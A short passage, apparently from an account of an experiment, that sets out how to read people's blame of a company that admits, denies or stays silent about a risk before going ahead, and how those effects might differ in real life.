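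If people condemned the decision equally in all three versions but condemned the denying company's statement more, admitting the risk would spare a company only the blame for lying. If they condemned the decision less after an admission, they would be partly forgiving the company for the risk itself. If they condemned it more, that would mean people think worse of a company that warns them and goes ahead. Any of these effects might change outside the experiment, where people hear warnings over several years, from executives they may already like or dislike, and can watch what the companies do next.
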